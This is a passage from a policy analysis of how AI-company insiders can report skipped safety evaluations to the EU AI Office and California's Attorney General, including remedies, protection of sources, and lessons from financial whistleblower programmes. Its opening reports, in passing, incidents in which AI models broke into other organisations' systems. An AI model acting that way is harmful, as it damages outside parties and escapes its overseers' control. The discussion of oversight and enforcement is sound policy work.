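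None of these reports connects the requests to a tip. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) links the requests to the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, and calls them a preliminary step before any formal investigation. A tip could still have influenced the questions without being reported, because the Commission would have good reason to hide it, but the public incidents are enough to explain why it wrote to the companies.

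The requests do suggest a way to protect a source. If the Office sends ten developers the same question about evaluating models before internal use, the one that skipped its evaluation has less reason to suspect an employee. But the Office must then check ten sets of answers, and 40 of its staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

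### From the evidence to a remedy in the EU

If the company's records confirm the tip, the Commission can open formal proceedings and send the company preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to submit a response of up to 50 pages, plus supporting evidence. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds the company acted intentionally or negligently. The run logs would show that the evaluation did not happen, but a memo in which a manager accepted this would be much stronger evidence of intent. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine, so a report from someone who has left the company may still be in time.

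Getting the company to run the evaluation is harder than it should be. The Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but this power does not cover Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate. It can require a company to reduce a systemic risk, but only after the Commission's own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict or withdraw the model, but that might be disproportionate if the company's evaluation would have found nothing.

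The most practical remedy may therefore be for the company to commit, during the structured dialogue, to run the evaluation, add safeguards if the result is bad and correct its report. The European Commission can make commitments to reduce systemic risks binding, and a company facing a fine has a strong reason to offer them. If waiting would risk serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can order interim measures after finding an apparent breach, and it can keep the model off the market.

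The evaluator has little say in this process. If a downstream provider's complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must let that provider give its views before deciding to close the proceedings without a fine. The regulation does not give whistleblowers this right.

### How California's Attorney General could investigate and sue

SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue but does not set out how to investigate. California's Government Code fills much of this gap by letting the Attorney General subpoena documents and witnesses, and send a company written questions, before suing. If the company refuses, a court can order it to comply.

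The Attorney General can therefore question employees under oath, which the AI Office cannot do. In this example, the investigators could call everyone on the evaluation team, including the person who sent the tip. That person's testimony would not stand out, so the state could use it in court without revealing who had come forward first.

Investigators would want the evaluation and access logs, which would show whether the test on the final version came before 2 March. They would also want the quarterly summary sent to OES, which might contain a different account of the same evaluation. Drafts of the published report could show who wrote the sentence about February and whether anyone questioned it, which matters for the company's good-faith defence. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text of published documents for five years, so a redaction should not stop the investigation.

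The Attorney General would then file a civil action and have to prove that a breach was more likely than not. SB 53 ties the size of the penalty to the severity of the violation but does not expressly allow a court to order the missing evaluation. The Attorney General could ask for such an order under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices, though the company might argue that SB 53 allows only penalties. In a settlement, the company could agree to run the evaluation without a court deciding whether it can order one.

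### When no law was broken

Now suppose the company never promised to repeat the evaluation. In January, the model came close to guiding a novice through making a pathogen. The final version is more capable, and the company releases it without another test. California law protects the evaluator's report to the Attorney General if the evaluator is a covered employee with reasonable cause for concern, but it is much less clear what the Attorney General can do with the report.

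According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation, and OES lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour. OES can receive information and pass it on, but it cannot order the company to run the test or withdraw the model. The company might even be able to challenge a subpoena if the Attorney General's office could not explain which possible violation it was investigating.

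The report may still lead investigators to a violation. If the company has published a summary that calls the risk low, investigators can ask what it based that conclusion on. They could also write to the company about the danger. If the company then kept calling the risk low, it would find it harder to argue later that it had acted reasonably and in good faith. The Attorney General could bring a public nuisance lawsuit, but would have to persuade a court to act against a danger that had not yet harmed anyone.

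The state can also send the report to a federal agency with expertise in biological weapons. That might produce a better assessment of the danger, but it would not give anyone the power to stop the release.

The AI Office is in a stronger position if the model is on the EU market. It can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, whether or not it suspects a breach. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk and fine it for refusing. An evaluator in San Francisco who wants the model examined may therefore have more reason to write to the AI Office than to California authorities, despite having weaker legal protection for doing so.

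### What outsiders could prove about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early public allegation under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, an outside group that monitors AI companies. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. A few days later, the Midas Project alleged that the release broke SB 53. It argued that the framework required a model at this level to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developer or works against it, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

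OpenAI denied this. It told Fortune that the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that it required these safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests, which measure related skills because no definitive test exists, and that its internal experts had confirmed the conclusion. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

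The Midas Project could establish a lot from public documents. Anyone could read the framework, see that OpenAI had classified the model as High, and check which safeguards the company described in its report on the model. If the framework clearly required the safeguards for every High model, those documents might almost be enough to prove a breach.

They could not show how OpenAI had understood the clause before the allegation. An employee might know whether the safety team had always read the clause the way the company later described, or whether managers adopted that reading when they realised the safeguards would not be ready. Internal evidence could also show how close the model came to the company's limit for autonomy and whether any of the experts disagreed. It might equally support OpenAI, for example if a 2025 memo already contained the narrower reading.

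A court would still have to decide what the framework required. SB 53 provides a good-faith defence for statements but not for failing to follow the framework, so an honest misreading might reduce the penalty without excusing the breach.

### Vague promises and technical disputes

OpenAI's clause was at least specific enough to argue about. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. Some have since published fuller frameworks, so these scores are partly out of date, but it remains unclear, as Stelling and colleagues note, what counts as a violation of a framework under SB 53.

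If the company in the example had promised to repeat the evaluation "where appropriate", the evaluator's facts would prove very little. The state would have to show that no reasonable developer could have considered the test unnecessary, or that nobody at the company had considered the question, so meeting notes would be more important evidence than evaluation logs.

Homewood and colleagues suggest making a framework easier to check by translating it into a list of controls and testing whether the company has implemented each one. For this promise, a control might require that the log of the final evaluation predate the first internal use. The method is meant for outside reviewers, but investigators could use it too. They would need to keep the controls close to the company's own words, because a court will not punish a company for missing a control that an investigator invented.

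Even a clear promise can lead to a technical dispute. The company might claim that the January and final versions were practically the same model, so the January result still applied. Lawyers cannot judge this from the version names, but an expert could examine the training done between the two versions, or run the evaluation on both and compare the results.

The Commission can appoint independent experts for its evaluations. It must consider whether they have had contracts with the model's provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months. That is sensible, but many of the people who know how to run these evaluations have recently worked for AI developers. Virkkunen has said that models are becoming harder to assess and that assessing them takes talent and time.

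California has no comparable panel of experts for SB 53 cases. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue that the state should strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. One member of their writing group, Michael Chen, has since joined OES, so the state is acquiring some of this expertise. The Attorney General could also hire outside experts for individual cases.

### Keeping the source out of the case

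A supervisor could easily expose the evaluator by asking for exactly what the evaluator described. If only five people attended the 27 February meeting where managers decided to skip the evaluation, the company would infer from a demand for its minutes that one of them had talked. The supervisor would get the same minutes, and reveal much less, by requesting records of all decisions about dangerous-capability evaluations from January to April.

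The Office must state the purpose of each request and specify the information it wants, and the AI Act requires authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary. The Office can still describe its purpose as checking the evaluations behind a released model, without mentioning a tip. Waiting for a routine occasion, such as the next model report, would better conceal the tip, but the public would be using an untested model in the meantime.

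The company's right to see the evidence is a greater danger to the person who supplied it. After the European Commission issues its preliminary findings, the company receives every document they mention, with confidential information removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see all the documents on the file without redactions, but they may not share them with the company. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold or redact a document if the likely harm to the person who supplied it outweighs the company's need to see it.

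It is unclear how these rules apply to a whistleblower's message. The right of access excludes confidential information and the Commission's internal documents, and either exclusion may cover the message. But the regulation treats people who voluntarily supply documents for formal proceedings as having agreed that the company may get access to those documents. This is hard to reconcile with the Office's promise to ask whistleblowers for consent before it reveals their identity. The company is less likely to see the message if the Office cites only copies of documents it obtained from the company. An employee should still write the message assuming that the company's outside lawyers might read it.

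In California, a court would normally treat an anonymous tip as hearsay if the state offered it to prove that the company skipped the evaluation, so the state would have to prove it with the logs and sworn testimony. The state's Evidence Code lets a public body refuse to name someone who reported a violation of law in confidence, if the need for secrecy outweighs the need for disclosure. That rule does not clearly protect someone who reported only a danger. To withhold that person's name, the state might have to rely on a more general privilege for official information.

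### Mistaken and malicious reports

The evaluator may be wrong. For example, a contractor might have repeated the evaluation in February and sent the results to a different team. A well-worded first request would reveal this quickly, because the company could produce the contractor's report and the investigators could check its date and the version tested. If the supervisor had already announced an investigation, it would have harmed the company needlessly, which is a good reason to keep the early steps confidential.

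Malicious reports are harder to recognise from the text alone. An employee with a grudge could describe a real meeting and invent the decision made there, and anyone can now use an AI model to produce a convincing fake screenshot. Investigators should treat an attached document as a clue to what the company's records may contain. If the company's logs contradict the document, the case should end. If the company cannot produce logs that it would normally keep, investigators should ask why.

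A whistleblower's motive matters less than the evidence. An engineer who reports a skipped evaluation out of resentment over a refused promotion may still be right that it was skipped. An investigation may also find a different breach from the one reported. For example, the team might have run the evaluation on time but left the worst result out of the published report.

### Sharing evidence between authorities

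The AI Office and California's Attorney General could each have half of the proof. The company might have told OES that the final evaluation took place in February, then told the AI Office that it took place in March. The two authorities would see the contradiction only if they compared the documents.

Neither authority can freely send its file to the other. The Osborne Clarke text of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. SB 53's rules on sharing employees' reports do not mention foreign authorities. The evaluator can instead report to both authorities and tell each one which documents the company has sent to the other.

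Sharing the tip inside the EU is easier. A national regulator that receives it can ask the Commission to use its powers over the model if the regulator needs this help to do its own work. But each additional authority that receives the tip adds people who may be able to work out who the evaluator is. The Office also has to consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model, but it can describe the risk to the Board without passing on the tip or revealing how it learned of the risk.

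## Do tips to regulators lead to action?

Tips to financial and competition regulators have led to fines and surprise inspections. There is no public evidence yet that a report through one of the AI channels has led to action, but these channels are new and confidential, so the lack of evidence reveals little about how well they work.

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025 but doesn't appear to have published how many reports it has received. New York's Attorney General doesn't seem to have released a figure either, although Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* warned companies to expect more whistleblowing after her call for tips. The California Attorney General's first annual report isn't due until 2027.

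The AI Office's information requests of August 2026 can be explained without a whistleblower's tip. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that retells a Euronews report, says the Office wrote to the two companies because it found the documents they had volunteered about that summer's break-ins insufficient. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that other requests went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the Office. The Office could see both of those failings for itself.

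### Where AI insiders took their concerns

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. The post had more than 115 million views by 9 September, according to *Scoop*, an Axios interview (Mills, 2026). Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

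Mills does not mention Coxon making any report to an authority. This doesn't show that Coxon distrusted the official routes, because he may have had nothing to report. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that it would in future because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He was objecting to the race itself, rather than to a specific incident such as a team skipping a promised test, where an employee can name the promise and the date. He wanted AI companies to coordinate and perhaps to pause, but neither the AI Office nor California's Attorney General has a clear power to make competitors slow down together.

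Coxon's claim could also be confirmed without an investigator. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct.

Daniel Kokotajlo's case in 2024 is even weaker evidence about today's channels, because they didn't exist then. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he left OpenAI and refused to sign its exit agreement, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. He was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed the "Right to Warn" letter. The paper also describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said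 it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Her colleagues could not know which account was true, and that uncertainty may discourage them from raising concerns anywhere.

A count of public warnings would also miss confidential reports, and the same person may both warn publicly and report confidentially. Insiders whom AIWI surveyed in 2025 said they wanted a dedicated channel, and one expected it to "help normalize and institutionalize whistleblowing". This suggests some would use one, but they answered before the AI Office's tool opened.

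### Results from older programmes

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks, insurers and investment firms, publishes quarterly figures on whistleblowing reports. According to Akin's *UK Whistleblowing Update* (2026), the FCA received 333 new reports between April and June 2026 and closed 395. It took "significant action to manage harm" in 14% of the closed cases, or about 55. Such action includes enforcement, restrictions on what a firm or individual may do, and mandatory expert reviews of firms.

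Akin describes the 14% as an 11.7% increase on the same quarter of 2025. If the firm means percentage points, the share was 2.3% a year earlier. If it means a relative increase, the share was already about 12.5% and has barely changed. The data cover only one quarter and don't show whether the FCA would have acted without the tips. The remaining 86% may still have been useful, because the FCA also uses reports for milder steps, such as writing to a firm, and for its general supervision.

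In a 2022 survey, more than 71% of responding whistleblowers were "extremely or somewhat dissatisfied" with how the FCA handled their reports, though dissatisfied people may have been more likely to answer. The survey measured satisfaction rather than how often the FCA acts on tips, and a regulator can act on more tips while losing the trust of the people who send them. In October 2026, the FCA ordered a review of its dealings with one whistleblower, Simon Andriesz, and then widened it after members of Parliament objected that the reviewer sat on the FCA's own board.

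AI staff whose employers mislead investors can report them to the SEC, which runs a much larger programme and pays for information. According to its annual report, the SEC received 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, over 14,000 of them from two people, and awarded more than $255 million to 47 people. The year before, it received 18,354 tips and paid almost $600 million to 68 people, including one award of $279 million.

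Dividing 47 by 24,980 does not give a success rate. The SEC pays an award only after a case succeeds, often years after the tip, so the two numbers describe different groups of people. Awards also require sanctions of more than $1 million, which excludes tips that led to smaller cases or persuaded a company to correct itself. The report shows that a tip programme can contribute to major cases, and that the count of tips depends heavily on a few prolific senders.

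AIWI notes that people outside the United States received 20% of SEC awards in 2021. This is encouraging for the AI Office, which also invites reports from abroad, although the SEC could offer those people money.

The European Commission's other whistleblower tools are more closely related to the AI Office's, but the Commission has published much less about them. Its competition tool received about 100 messages a year between 2017 and early 2023, according to Competition Policy International's *EU Competition Watchdog Opens Merger Whistleblower Hotline*. The Commission said these messages had contributed to successful investigations, but didn't say how many. Two lawyers, Hubert and Vaz D'Almeida, have urged it to regularly publish the number of tips it receives and the number of formal and informal investigations it opens because of them. They want it to reconsider the tool if the tips lead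 to pointless investigations that burden innocent companies.

The whistleblower tool for the Digital Markets Act opened on 30 April 2024 and received 20 submissions that year, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2025). There seems to be no published count for the corresponding tool under the Digital Services Act.

None of those 20 submissions could have started the first two big DMA cases, because the Commission opened both investigations in March 2024, before the tool existed. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). Insiders may have helped later. But the Commission also needed them less than an AI regulator would, because app developers could read the terms that Apple imposed on them and anyone with a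 Facebook account could see that Meta was asking users to pay or consent to tracking. Outsiders cannot observe a safety test inside an AI developer in the same way.

National competition authorities give a better idea of what anonymous tips can lead to. Denmark's authority said that about 10% of its anonymous submissions had led to follow-up investigations, some with surprise inspections, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Launches Competition Law Anonymous Whistleblower Tool* (2017). Germany's Federal Cartel Office had received more than 1,400 anonymous tips since 2012. One of them preceded a €75 million fine on parts manufacturers in 2015, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU Antitrust Enforcement 2.0* (2017). These figures are almost a decade old and are the authorities' own accounts of their programmes. An investigation may also end without finding anything.

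### What researchers have found

Programme statistics track what happened to tips. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, instead examines who first brought 216 alleged frauds to light. The cases involved large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and came from shareholder lawsuits, excluding those that looked frivolous. Employees brought 17% of the alleged frauds to light, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

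Employees therefore exposed more of these frauds than the financial regulator or the auditors did, but still only about one in six. The study covers only discovered frauds, so it cannot show what share of all frauds employees reveal. It also does not measure regulator-run channels specifically, since some of these employees went to journalists or lawyers.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), a later paper by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, estimates how much fraud stays hidden. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients had to find new auditors, and investors and regulators examined them unusually closely. The researchers compared the frauds that emerged at those companies with the frauds found elsewhere, and concluded that only about a third come to light in normal times. Nobody has a comparable estimate for breaches by AI developers, so it is unknown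 how many violations go unreported when a channel receives few tips.

In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), Andrew Call and colleagues examined whether whistleblowers make a difference once a case exists. They matched American enforcement actions over false financial statements with government records of employees' allegations. In cases with a whistleblower, companies and individuals received higher penalties, executives received longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner.

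This could be because insiders supply good evidence, or because employees come forward mainly about the worst frauds. The researchers controlled for many features of the companies and the misconduct, but they could not assign whistleblowers to cases at random. Their sample also leaves out every tip that didn't end in an enforcement action, so it cannot show how often tips lead to enforcement.

Other studies use changes in the law to get better evidence of cause and effect. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos examined the False Claims Act, which lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money. Appeals courts in different parts of the United States had made these rewards easier or harder to obtain. They found that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits, and that the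 government joined, or the defendant settled, a larger share of them. That share would probably have fallen if the money had mainly attracted opportunists.

In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimate that the SEC's whistleblower rewards made companies newly exposed to them 12% to 22% less likely to commit accounting fraud. They compared these companies with others that already faced similar rewards under state laws, for which the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC programme, should have changed less. The estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and the researchers had to infer fraud from cases and warning signs visible to outsiders.

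Workplace safety regulation is closer to what AI supervisors do. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees sent more safety complaints to the federal regulator after their states raised unemployment benefits. Losing a job costs less when benefits are higher, so this suggests that fear of retaliation had stopped some employees from complaining. Higher benefits would matter little to an AI engineer with shares worth millions, but the same fear could be much stronger because the engineer has so much more to lose.

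### The argument over rewards

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a successful case. The AI Office pays no rewards, according to AIWI, and SB 53 provides for none.

One reason to pay whistleblowers is that AI staff can lose a lot of money by speaking out, as Kokotajlo's equity shows. Protection from retaliation compensates people only after they have lost their income and won a dispute, whereas a large reward might persuade someone to take the risk. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where the government is a major customer and the False Claims Act offers rewards, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, but together with the study by Dey and colleagues, this is fairly good evidence that rewards help bring fraud to light.

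Kokotajlo and Coxon acted without any prospect of a reward. This doesn't show that AI staff don't need one, as some people infer, because colleagues who shared a concern but stayed silent until their shares vested don't appear in any count.

In 2014, British financial regulators told Parliament that they had seen no evidence that rewards improved the number or quality of reports. The later American studies weaken that claim, at least for fraud. The British government has since moved towards rewards and is consulting on a scheme for the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud and corruption. Akin thinks the scheme's success will depend on whether the office has the resources to run it.

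Critics also worry about weak tips, which can accumulate quickly, as the SEC's two prolific senders show. The SEC can spread the work over a large staff, but the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Reviewing worthless reports leaves its staff less time to examine models.

A whistleblower who expects a share of the fine may wait for a breach to grow, or report a missed test only after the model's release has made it a clear violation. This delay could be more dangerous in AI than in accounting fraud, where it costs investors money, because people could die if the model can help someone make a pathogen. The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably and increase it if they first used the company's internal process, and an AI programme could copy both rules. Defence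 lawyers would still question paid witnesses about the money.

The most practical objection is that there may be no penalty money to share with whistleblowers. The table applies the SEC's award percentages to the penalties AI developers can face.

| Outcome of the case | Maximum penalty | Reward at 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of California's SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 to $300,000 |
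| A repeat violation in Illinois, from 2027 | $3 million | $300,000 to $900,000 |
| An AI Act fine on a company with €10 billion in annual turnover | €300 million | €30 million to €90 million |
| An order to correct a breach, without a fine | None | None |
| A dangerous release that broke no law | None | None |

The European figure comes from the AI Act's maximum fine for GPAI providers, which is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). Fines that large are likely to be rare. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year.

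In California, a reward set as a percentage of the penalty would be a poor match for the risk. The whistleblower's share of even the maximum penalty for one violation would be much less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. That penalty also wouldn't qualify for a reward under the SEC's rules, which require more than $1 million. A covered employee who reported a lawful but catastrophic danger would get nothing, although that report might be the most valuable one the state receives.

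A fixed payment from public funds would avoid some of these problems. Britain's competition authority offered up to £100,000 for information about cartels in 2017, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog, and has since raised the limit to £250,000. A similar sum would not replace an engineer's shares, but it could cover a lawyer and several months of lost salary. Because the payment wouldn't grow with the fine, it would give nobody a reason to delay reporting. The AI regulator would have to decide which reports deserved payment when no penalty had confirmed them, perhaps by asking whether the information led it to examine a risk it hadn't known about.

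### How far experience from finance applies

The FCA and the SEC supervise thousands of companies, while only a handful of developers build the most capable AI models. The DMA, which applied to seven companies at the end of 2024, is a better guide to how many reports the AI Office might receive. If reports arrived at the same rate as through the DMA tool, the AI Office would get about 30 a year. If it followed up on a tenth of them, as the Danish authority did, it would open about three investigations. This estimate is crude, but it shows why the annual percentage of reports investigated would mean little, since one more case could change it by a third.

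With so few companies, supervisors can also get to know each one well. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. An official who already follows a developer's frameworks and model reports may quickly see why an employee's tip matters, whereas a financial regulator's intake staff may never have heard of the firm a tip is about.

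Fewer witnesses would probably come forward about each breach at an AI developer than in financial whistleblower programmes, because teams inside developers are small. Hundreds of employees across dozens of branches may know about a bank's misleading sales practice, whereas only five people may know that a developer dropped a safety test.

Accounting fraud is also easier to define than inadequate safety work, because investigators can usually establish how much revenue a company really had. The closest financial equivalent to a developer's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk may be Britain's Consumer Duty, which has required financial firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers since the summer of 2023. Employees have readily reported suspected breaches of it. According to Akin, it featured in 13.2% of whistleblowing reports in the year to March 2024, 35.4% in the year to March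 2026, and almost 60% between April and June 2026.

Enforcement has been slower. The FCA has opened 11 enforcement investigations into possible breaches of the Consumer Duty, and a House of Lords committee recently criticised the lack of enforcement in insurance. Where frameworks are vague, AI supervisors could face the same imbalance. They might receive many credible reports that a developer's safety work was poor, but few that establish a violation.

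The studies of financial misconduct mostly measure penalties, settlements and prison sentences, which come after the harm. A regulator can recover money from a fraudulent company years later and return some of it to investors. But if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, other people can keep copies whatever a court decides, so a tip that leads to a large fine two years later may have come too late to reduce the risk.
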